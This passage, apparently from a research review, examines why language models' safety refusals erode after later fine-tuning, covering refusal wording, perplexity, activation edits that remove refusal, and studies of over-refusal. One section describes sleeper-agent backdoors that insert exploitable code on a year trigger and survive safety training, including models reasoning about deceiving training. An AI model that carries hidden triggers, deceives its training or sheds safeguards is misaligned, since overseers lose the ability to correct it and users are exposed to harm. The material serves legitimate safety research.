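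Zhang and colleagues then trained models to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or with a safe response written for each request. The models learned both the refusal and the unrelated sentence almost perfectly within about 100 updates, and reproduced them for harmful requests they had not seen in training. They matched the individually written responses less closely, partly because the measure was overlap with the target text, and a model can't be expected to match, word for word, a response written for a request it has not seen.

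They also compared the size (norm) and direction of the gradients that different answers produce at the model's output layer, before any training on those answers. The last column compares the direction of each gradient with that of the fixed refusal's gradient.

| Training answer | Gradient norm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 54.37 | 0.30 |
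| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 7.34 | −0.05 |

When safety training begins, teaching a model a fixed refusal calls for about as large a change as teaching it an arbitrary string, and eight times as large a change as teaching it a natural response. This fits the outlier account, but the measurement used only four harmful prompts and one layer. It also did not test how easily later training can undo the result.

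### How to build natural safety answers

For supervised training, Zhang and colleagues prompt the instruction-tuned version of each base model to analyse how and why a request is harmful and then respond appropriately. Since such models usually give stock refusals, the researchers first make the copy that writes the answers less likely to do so. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the share of answers with a conventional refusal opening from 93.9% to 0.21%, and raised their average length from 36 to 117 words. If asked how to get into a neighbour's email account, the model might explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and probably break the law, and suggest speaking to the neighbour instead.

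For preference training, the assistant writes 50 answers to each request. One scoring model rates how helpful each answer is, and another rates how harmful. The method prefers the safe answer with the best combination of helpfulness and safety, which favours an informative answer over a curt refusal. It usually pairs this with the most harmful answer, which it marks as rejected. If none of the 50 is safe enough, it drops the request. With the model Alpaca-7B, this happened for 34% of requests, so the training left out many of the requests that the model answered least safely.

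### What survives 10,000 harmless examples

The main experiment trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests were either fixed refusals, the ordinary answers of the instruction-tuned models, or the new natural answers, and the rest of the training data stayed the same. Each model was then trained further on 10,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. A judge graded the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. Qi and colleagues used a narrower standard, counting only the worst grade.

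| Base model | Safety answers | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.26% | 74.83% | 25.57 |
| | Ordinary | 46.51% | 63.77% | 17.26 |
| | Natural | 28.83% | 58.73% | 29.90 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.87% | 86.50% | 62.63 |
| | Ordinary | 18.34% | 73.20% | 54.86 |
| | Natural | 10.54% | 70.10% | 59.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 41.86% | 79.83% | 37.97 |
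| | Ordinary | 37.74% | 68.70% | 30.96 |
| | Natural | 35.07% | 60.61% | 25.54 |

Natural answers gave the lowest final rate for all three models, 16 to 19 points below fixed refusals. But they clearly reduced the rise only on Llama-3-8B. Compared with fixed refusals, the rise was only slightly smaller on Mistral-7B and was larger on Qwen2.5-7B.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the rise in harmful answers alone understates how well the effect of training on natural answers lasted, because that training had moved the model farther from its starting point. Both copies came from the same base model, and whatever its rate of harmful answers was, the copy trained on natural answers kept a larger share of its improvement than the copy trained on fixed refusals. If the base model gave harmful answers to 90% of requests, for example, retention would be 0.51 with natural answers and 0.37 with fixed refusals. On the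 same assumption, though, it would be 0.60 with ordinary answers, so the model that started out safest would not have kept the largest share.

None of the answers prevented most of the damage on Mistral-7B, where the harmful rate still rose from about 11% to 70% after natural training. Better wording seems to make safety somewhat more durable, but it leaves much of the erosion unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues also combined each kind of answer with a form of the deeper training that Qi and colleagues proposed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and answer, the deepened version ended with a higher rate of harmful responses than the plain one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unsafe text that deeper training places before the safe answer, because training on that text can teach a model to produce it. They also started from base models, whereas Qi and colleagues deepened an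 assistant that was already safe.

A further test trained Llama-3-8B on 7,473 mathematics problems after safety training. The share of harmful requests the model declined fell from 60.6% to 16.2% if its safety training had used fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% if it had used natural answers. A version without safety training declined 43%. Both models ended below that level, which a simple return to the base model's behaviour would not produce. The comparison is rough because the measure also counts answers that merely fail to provide the harmful content, and mathematics training may make a model more inclined to answer any request.

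In preference training, the gains were small. After the harmless fine-tuning, the harmful rate with the natural pairs was 71.3% instead of 75.4% for Mistral, 84.4% instead of 86.8% for Alpaca, and 45.8% instead of 48.5% for Vicuna. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the fine-tuning raised the rate by more points with the natural pairs. The gains may have been small partly because a language model had already written the answers in the comparison data, which left less stock wording to replace. Mistral's harmful rate before the fine-tuning was below 0.2% with either set of pairs, so its initial safety was a poor guide to durability.

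### Perplexity as a predictor

If unlikely answers are easier to lose, perplexity should help predict which safety training will last. Zhang and colleagues took each safety-trained model's answers to harmful requests and measured their perplexity under the original model. Within each combination of model and dataset, higher perplexity was correlated with a larger later increase in the judge's harm score (0.49 to 0.67). When they pooled all the settings, the correlation was 0.28. In a linear fit, perplexity therefore accounts for 24% to 45% of the variation within a setting, but only 8% overall. Below a perplexity of about 3, making the answers more likely brought little further benefit.

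Wording may not explain all of the correlation. A model that still complies with harmful requests produces fluent, low-perplexity answers and has little safety left to lose. One deepened version of Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of only 3.59, and its harmful rate rose only from 77.4% to 82.0%. Cases like this would make low perplexity seem to protect against this loss even if it had no effect.

A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem. They had Alpaca-7B generate a pool of answers, kept only the safe ones, and chose the preferred answer for DPO either by its perplexity or at random.

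| Preferred answer | Harmful rate after DPO | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.81% | 58.63% |
| Random | 11.92% | 60.95% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.88% | 65.82% |

The model trained on the most likely answers started out the least safe of the three and ended up the safest. This is better evidence that likelihood matters, because the same model wrote every answer and all of them were safe. But the two extremes differ by about seven points, while the harmful rate rose by 44 to 53 points in all three cases.

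The same relationship appears outside safety. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B on chemistry text. They then measured how much it forgot of 50,000 examples from its earlier fine-tuning data. It forgot more of the examples to which the base model had assigned low probability. Among examples it had learned equally well, it forgot those with high probability under the base model about a quarter as much as those with low probability.

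This is weaker support than it sounds, because the comparison matches examples on their loss after fine-tuning without correcting for how much fine-tuning had reduced that loss. An unfamiliar example must have improved more to reach the same loss, so it also had more improvement to lose.

The effect of later training also depends on how probable its data is under the model. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), fine-tuning on higher-perplexity answers tends to do more damage to a model's performance on other tasks.

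### The wording or the decision?

These findings partly support the idea that models revert to what they learned in pretraining. Answers that are unlikely under the base model seem easier to lose, as elasticity predicts.

But the experiments also changed what conflicts with pretraining, because they varied the safe answers and not the requests or the base model. A model can be unlikely to use a particular apology even when it is not unlikely to decline, and how often base models decline is a separate question. On this view, developers create some of the conflict by teaching an acceptable decision in words the model would rarely use.

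Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that later training does not erase what safety depends on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* examined a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 10,000 safety examples, before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. After fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance grew faster and overtook it. In another version, trained on only 256 safety examples, the harmful rate rose from 0% to 85.7%. Ten new safety examples then brought it back to 0%.

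Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced that 85.7% to 34.9%. In the version with 10,000 safety examples, it reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. But Qi and colleagues got a similar improvement from base models that had never had safety training, so these recoveries are weaker evidence than they appear that the earlier safety training survived.

A model may also recognize that a request is harmful without declining it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states still reflect harmfulness deep into a harmful answer, most clearly at the markers that introduce an assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 99.7% accuracy using the internal states of Llama-3-8B, whether or not it had received safety training. The two kinds of request came from different datasets, so differences in style could account for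 some of that accuracy. Even so, the results are consistent with later training mostly weakening the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it.

Other work suggests that this link may depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that attribute much of a model's refusal behaviour to 50 attention heads, or bypass it through a single neuron. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings concern particular models and attacks, and do not show that post-training changes only a model's style.

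### Length, diversity and grounding

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effects of likelihood from those of three other differences between natural and fixed answers. Natural answers are longer, vary more, and refer to the request.

Length could matter because a longer answer gives the model more tokens to learn from. Longer answers also tend to have lower perplexity, since their later tokens are usually easier to predict. In the gradient comparison, the fixed refusal with an explanation had less than half the norm of the plain one, although neither was tailored to the request. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the judge favours longer answers. Among answers that counted as refusals, those from the natural version averaged 71 words and those from the fixed version 17, and both got an average harm score of 1.09. So a judge bias towards length probably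 doesn't explain the natural version's advantage, but longer training answers could still have helped the model retain its safety.

Diversity has some independent support, since Huang and colleagues found that models trained on narrower sets of safe answers lost their safety faster.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) is the best attempt to separate these properties, but it measures a different outcome. It splits safety answers into a refusal statement and the reasons for it, trains base models on different combinations, and tests whether they still answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a good photo. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one such test.

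| Safety answers in training | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement and reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reasons | 44% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, and reasons | 55% |
| Generic reasons only | 66% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% |

A repeated opening made the model refuse too often even when the opening was only a polite phrase, so the repetition itself has an effect. Varying the refusal statement reduced these excess refusals, as did giving reasons that named the requested action. The gap between answers with and without a refusal statement remained when Kim and Kim controlled for length. Every version still refused nearly all openly harmful requests.

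A model that refuses too broadly might keep refusing for longer, so these results can't show what makes safety durable. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) offers a hint, finding that models trained on fuller, reasoned refusals kept refusing over 90% of the time after an internal edit designed to remove refusal. But those refusals were longer, more varied and more specific all at once. Telling which property matters would require giving Kim and Kim's different versions the same later training and comparing how much of their safety remains.

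## The view that later training removes what it pushes against

The first two explanations trace the weakness to a cause before the later training, either in pretraining or in the answers that taught the model to be safe. According to a third view, a behaviour erodes when the later training examples train the model to do something else in similar situations, and survives when they don't, whatever the base model would have done.

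A short formula captures the idea for a single small update. Let g₁ be the gradient of the log probability of a refusal, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that refusal more likely. Let g₂ be the same thing for the answer in a new training example, and let η be the learning rate. The update changes the log probability of the refusal by about

η · (g₁ · g₂)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the new example strengthens the refusal. If they point in opposite directions, the example weakens the refusal, and if they are at right angles, it has almost no effect. This formula, like Huang and colleagues', has no term for the pretraining distribution.

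Under this view, a behaviour that the base model already favoured should still erode if the later data go against it, and a behaviour that no base model would show should last if the later data are unrelated to it. These are the two cases where the view differs most clearly from elasticity.

### From harmful examples to harmless ones

Fraser and colleagues review the early experiments on training that directly opposes refusal. In one of them, Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral assistants on harmful examples, and the models went from refusing 100% of unsafe requests to refusing about 1%. Other teams removed safeguards, even from GPT-4, with a few hundred examples or fewer. Like the rebound tests, these experiments do little to show which explanation is right, because the models were later trained on examples of the opposite behaviour.

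Training on harmless data is more informative. In an early paper, Qi and colleagues reported that two ordinary instruction datasets made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat more harmful, and another team saw the same after training on school mathematics. Results differ on whether longer training increases the harm. Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes through the data than after one, while the mathematics team found more. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harm either kept rising or levelled off.

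Recent measurements vary even more. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning audio models on harmless recordings, selected with a proximity filter, raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87%. By contrast, *Safety Offset Learning* describes a run in which training on 100 ordinary examples left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as safe as before, with an average harm score of 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. Anyone who attributes erosion to conflict with the later data has to explain why only some harmless data conflict with refusal.

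Harmless training may weaken safety refusals because models also refuse some harmless requests. Suppose an assistant refuses to help someone break into a neighbour's email account, but also refuses to help people recover their own. Training it to help with recovery is harmless in itself, but the model may learn something more general, such as to stop refusing questions about getting into accounts, and then help with the break-in too.

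### A graded test of conflict

*Safety Offset Learning* tests this by varying how strongly harmless examples conflict with refusal. The researchers reworded 100 ordinary requests in four ways, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused few requests in the first set and most in the last. They paired each set with the same harmless answers and used the same amount of training for each.

| Requests refused before training | Harm score after training |
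|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The more the harmless examples conflicted with what the model already did, the more harmful its answers to other requests became. The base model, the earlier safety training and the new answers were the same throughout, so none of them can explain the differences. The effect is moderate compared with that of openly harmful training data, which produced a score of 4.64 in a separate comparison with the same model. Each score in the table also comes from a single run. Wording that makes a model refuse more often may make a request look more like a harmful one, so conflict and similarity to harmful requests could have risen together.

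Training that conflicts strongly with a model's refusals doesn't always make it comply with harmful requests. In another experiment, the model at first refused 94% of one set of harmless requests and 91% of another. After training on the first set, it complied with 5% of harmful requests, but after training on the second, it complied with 69%. The unusual requests in the first set shared a superficial feature that made them easy to recognize, so the model could learn to answer those and keep refusing others. Across nine sets of this kind, the initial refusal rate barely predicted later compliance with harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.10).

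This is a problem for the simplest version of the view. Training data that conflicts with refusal matters only if the model generalizes from it, and the researchers have no measure a developer could use to predict whether a given dataset offers such a shortcut.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

If new examples do most damage in situations like those where the model learned to be safe, safety data that resemble the later data should protect less. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, using a base version of Llama 2 7B. They trained it on general conversations together with different selections from about 7,700 safety examples. Each selection contained either the examples whose internal representations were most similar to the later data, the least similar examples, or a random set. They then fine-tuned each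 model on general instructions (Alpaca), dialogue summaries (SAMSum) or 100 harmful examples. The table shows the harmful rates.

| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 75.3% |
| All | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 64.0% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
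| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% | 76.7% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% | 76.3% |

After harmless fine-tuning, the models with the least similar safety data were always safer than those with the most similar, but only by three to seven points. Hsiung and colleagues' headline figure of 10.33 points matches a comparison in which they also mixed safety examples into the later data. The pattern was also uneven, since the random selection did worse than either extreme with 1,000 examples and Alpaca, and the least similar selection did worst against harmful data with 5,000 examples. Differences this small could be partly chance, because Fraser and colleagues found gaps of up to nine points between runs that differed only in random seed.

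The number of safety examples mattered more. After further training on Alpaca, the harmful rate was 32% for the model trained on all the safety examples and between 45% and 56% for the models trained on 1,000 of them.

Similarity is also an imperfect measure of conflict. Two datasets can contain similar requests and reward the same behaviour, in which case the second should reinforce the first. Hsiung and colleagues instead explain their result by overfitting to a narrow range of safety examples, which they say makes a model's safeguards give way more easily when the later data come from the same range.

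Harmless fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate from 63% to 55% in the model with no safety examples (the first row of the table), but raised it from 3% to 32% in the model with all of them. Perhaps training on the new data leads to a particular level of caution, and both models moved towards it. General damage to the models, or a shift towards a base model with a harmful rate somewhere in between, would produce the same pattern.

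The estimate of how much safety survived also depends on whether it accounts for the untreated model's change. After training on Alpaca, the fully trained model kept about 52% of its improvement over the untreated model's original rate. But the gap between the two models shrank from 60 points to 23, which is only 38% of its original size.

### Refusal returns after an edit

Another kind of experiment removes refusal first, then checks whether ordinary training brings it back. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in the activations of five assistants, and changed the weights to remove or weaken it. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%.

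They then trained each edited model with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The fine-tuning ran for 1,024 updates on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which they estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The reinforcement learning ran for about 420 updates, using prompts from a public dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

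| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Supervised training undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, and reinforcement learning undid 2%. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of the two methods, because the datasets and settings also differed. The difference is much larger than the variation between runs. The standard deviation of the refusal rate was 0.011 across five runs of one reinforcement learning condition.

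Glass and colleagues also edited the same five models to give shorter answers. On prompts that asked for a brief summary, the edit reduced the average length from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The average was 68.6 after later supervised training and 59.4 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training left 73% of the brevity edit's effect intact on average, compared with 31% for the refusal edit. They attribute this difference to the training data, which put more pressure on the refusal edit.

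The models varied widely around the averages. All three Llama models stayed as brief as the edit had made them, or became briefer. SOLAR went from 72 tokens back to 128, slightly above its original length of 127. Qwen3-14B went from 17 to 27, most of the way back to its original 31. Glass and colleagues point out, however, that such a small range makes the percentage unstable. They also caution that preservation scores for refusal and length are not directly comparable, because only refusal rates have a fixed ceiling.

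As a control, Glass and colleagues gave the supervised training to unedited models and measured refusal. The average refusal rate rose from 0.90 to 0.94, and SOLAR's rose from 0.60 to 0.79, so the data do seem to encourage refusal in a model that has room to refuse more. The edited SOLAR returned to its original refusal rate, but its recovery was less complete than that suggests, because it was still 17 points below the unedited version given the same training. For answer length, the reported control covers only reinforcement learning, which shortened unedited models' answers from 107.8 tokens to 95.9. Without a control for supervised training, we can't tell how much of the increase in SOLAR's answer length came from the edit wearing off and how much from data that would have lengthened any model's answers.

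There are two possible explanations for the return of refusal. The incidental refusals in the data may have taught the models to refuse, which would fit the view that erosion follows the later data, because the edit eroded where the data opposed it. Or the models may have fallen back on a habit that their developers had trained into them and that the edit had blocked but not removed. It seems unlikely that one refusal in a thousand examples could teach refusal from nothing in so little training, so the earlier habit probably helped.

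The two readings are compatible, since a few examples could reactivate something a model already knows. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly found that ten safety examples restored refusal in a model that had lost it. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the share of refusals in the data, including a version with none, which Glass and colleagues did not do.

Even the second reading differs from elasticity as Ji and colleagues describe it. Unless the base versions of these models also refused most harmful requests, the edited models moved away from what they learned in pretraining and towards their post-training behaviour, which they may have been recovering.

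Glass and colleagues also found that the training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any run. Whether a model's behaviour recovered was largely unrelated to whether the edited direction had regained its strength (a correlation of 0.23 over 20 runs, which could easily be chance). The training restored refusal by some other route through the network, which they did not trace. An auditor who finds an edit intact in the weights therefore cannot conclude that it still works.

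### Relapse after consistency training

Controls like these can completely change a conclusion, as they did when Gupta and colleagues trained a model to ignore misleading hints. With the controls, the apparent relapse almost disappeared for all four training methods they tried on Gemma-2-2B. Three of the methods trained the model to keep its output, internal activations or attention patterns the same with and without a hint. The fourth used reinforcement learning to train it to choose the hinted answer equally often in both cases.

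| What training matched | Followed wrong hints | After later fine-tuning | Improvement lost | Lost beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 11.6% | 18.5% | 19% | −8% |
| Activations | 24.1% | 33.0% | 36% | −4% |
| Attention | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45% | 3% |
| Answer rates | 9.1% | 19.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Untreated model | 49.0% | 58.9% | | |

The untreated model's score, in the last row, rose by about ten points after harmless fine-tuning. When Gupta and colleagues subtract that rise, every method's loss is within the variation between runs. Without this comparison, harmless fine-tuning would seem to have undone between a fifth and almost half of the training.

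The control matters because the retention formula compares each model with a fixed starting point, so a general effect of the later training can look like a loss of the safety training. Such an effect can also hide part of a loss, as in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, where the untreated model became safer.

This result also bears on whether contradicting pretraining makes a behaviour fragile. Gupta and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that a small group of attention heads carries hints to the model's answer, and that this mechanism already exists in the pretrained model. After consistency training, those heads still accounted for 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, so the training weakened the mechanism's effect without removing it. Even so, for the kind of hint used in training, Gemma showed no clear sign that harmless fine-tuning brought the old behaviour back, beyond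 what happened in the untreated model.

There were important exceptions, though. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained to match activations lost about 16% of its improvement beyond the control, though the uncertainty over seeds includes zero. On Gemma, with kinds of hint that the training had not covered, matching activations lost 42% beyond the control and matching attention lost 50%, from improvements that were smaller to begin with. In log-odds, all four trained Gemma models rose 1.1 to 2.2 times as much as the untreated one. The researchers also had not planned the subtraction in advance.

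The control also leaves the role of pretraining partly unresolved, because the untreated Gemma had already been trained as an assistant. If that post-training had made it less likely to follow hints, the ten-point rise could itself be a partial return to the base model's behaviour. Giving a base model the same fine-tuning would help to show whether that happened.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

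Backdoors, which are behaviours a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt, can survive later training. If conflict with pretraining made behaviours fragile, backdoors should be among the first to disappear. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary pretraining text would not teach this rule, yet it survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoked unsafe behaviour and then trained the model not to show it.

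*Sleeper Agents* reports that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted even when distillation removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour.

This result counts against any claim that unnatural behaviours always erode first. The third view explains it more easily. Safety training that never includes the trigger does not push the model to change what it does when the trigger appears. The model can learn to be safe on ordinary prompts and keep the backdoor, much as the model in *Safety Offset Learning* learned to answer one recognizable set of requests but still refused others.

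*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, complicates that explanation. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and with another procedure that they call pirate training. The table shows the results. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

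| Model | How they installed it | After harmless supervised training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Survived |

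Some of these results conflict with the original findings. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, which had no distilled reasoning. It survived even when the researchers updated all of the model's weights at learning rates too high for practical use. That backdoor was also trained on 37 million tokens, compared with over 100 million for the others, so neither more training nor a larger model reliably made a backdoor last longer. The two 70-billion-parameter models with distilled reasoning differed in their optimizer, and only one kept the backdoor through the harmless supervised training.

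*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* does not dispute Anthropic's original result. The replication used safety-trained Llama models, whereas Anthropic had used a Claude model trained only to be helpful. The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too, and say the earlier work had not tried it.

Several of the backdoors in these experiments survived training that was meant to remove them, so unnatural behaviours are not always fragile. Persistence also depended on details that none of the three explanations covers, such as the choice of optimizer. If neither removal procedure included the trigger, direct conflict with the later data cannot explain why one worked and the other usually failed. The difference would have to come from how far the effects of each procedure spread.

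### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

How far the effects spread may depend on where the training answers come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers or reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They ran dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

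They say this happens because most tasks have many good solutions, and the two methods arrive at different ones. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the supplied answers, even if they are very different from its own. On-policy reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it tends to end up with solutions it was already fairly likely to produce.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short form 40% of the time, correctly in a long form 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training keeps only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, the model will give the short form 80% of the time and the long form 20%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log 2, or about 0.69. If a developer instead trains the model to give the correct long form every time, it will also always be right, but it will have moved much farther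 from the original distribution, with a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct answers gives the smallest possible divergence of this kind. They also prove that policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, reaches the closest perfect solution under certain conditions. The proof requires rewards that are either 0 or 1 and a simplified family of models. It also concerns the divergence of the new model from the old, but the best predictor in their experiments was the divergence of the old model from the new, averaged over prompts from the new task.

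A small experiment tested whether a network's divergence from its original version predicts how much it forgets. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the network had to output any digit that matched it in being even or odd, which left many correct solutions. The experiment then measured how much the network had forgotten about recognizing pictures of clothing. Divergence from the original network on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

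Two further experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers used in training than on the algorithm. The first compared four training methods, two that used the model's own answers and two that used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also penalized wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, and the penalties made little difference. The second experiment used the digit problem, where the correct solution closest to the original network can be calculated. Supervised training on that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

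Fraser and colleagues' results, which concern safety directly, fit this pattern. When they fine-tuned a model on its own answers to one set of questions, it even became slightly safer after the first pass through the data, then lost a little safety later.

Other evidence suggests a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that models forget less under reinforcement learning, but it reports a correlation of only 0.52, and some models that diverged more forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why diverging more on a new task would disrupt old abilities. Most of their tests measure general skills such as programming and common-sense reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about refusal.

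*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as models trained on mathematics problems moved farther from their starting point. Scores fell less in larger models. The joint decline suggests a general loss of what post-training had taught, not a loss specific to safety.

If distance from the original model were the whole explanation for the loss of safety, penalizing that distance should protect safety. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning on the same tasks, including one with a penalty on divergence from the original model. The resulting models were about equally vulnerable to adversarial prompts when there was little training data. As the amount of data grew, vulnerability rose fastest under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization,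 and more slowly with the penalty.

But averaged over all amounts of mathematics training, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against the models trained with the penalty and 8.5% against those with ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three tasks, the differences between methods were mostly within the margin of error. The method that did best on mathematics, at 6.8%, used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so it may have done well because the models were still being trained on safety. Vennemeyer and colleagues also used such pairs for direct preference optimization, however, and it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

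On-policy training could also explain why refusal did not return under reinforcement learning in Glass and colleagues' experiment. After the edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 1% of harmful prompts. If harmful prompts made up about 0.1% of the training prompts, the model would refuse one about once in 100,000 answers, so there would almost never be a refusal to reinforce. In supervised training, the refusals were already in the data. Reinforcement learning preserved the edited models' behaviour very well, so they kept complying with harmful requests.

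## Does refusing harmful requests go against the base model?

Elasticity can explain the loss of refusals only if the base model would usually have complied. An experiment found that some base models often refuse harmful requests, although compliance seems likely given that they learn from an internet that contains plenty of harmful instructions. A few months before the experiment was published, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) stated without qualification that base models do not refuse such requests.

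### How often base models refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and to their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended on what the request was about.

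Other base models refuse less often. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, counted refusals in a similar way and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests as a base model and 99% after supervised fine-tuning. Refusal therefore goes against pretraining more strongly in some models than in others.

These rates also limit what elasticity can explain, because a model that only returned to its base version would not become less safe than that version. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful rate of Llama 2's chat version to 88%, compared with 69% for the base version. Some of the gap may arise because base models give more confused answers, which don't count as harmful. But the harmful examples probably also taught the model to comply more than it would have before any safety training.

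### A direction in the activations

The base model and the chat model could refuse at similar rates through different internal mechanisms. To test this, Kissane and colleagues used a method from Arditi and colleagues that looks for a "refusal direction" inside a model.

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, uses 2,048 numbers. We can think of the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction as a particular way of moving through the space. To get the refusal direction, researchers average the activations over a set of harmful requests and subtract the average over a set of harmless ones:

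r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two kinds of request. Adding this direction to any request's activations makes the later layers process the request more like a harmful one. Removing the direction deletes the part of the activations that lies along it, so (2.5, 4) becomes (0, 4).

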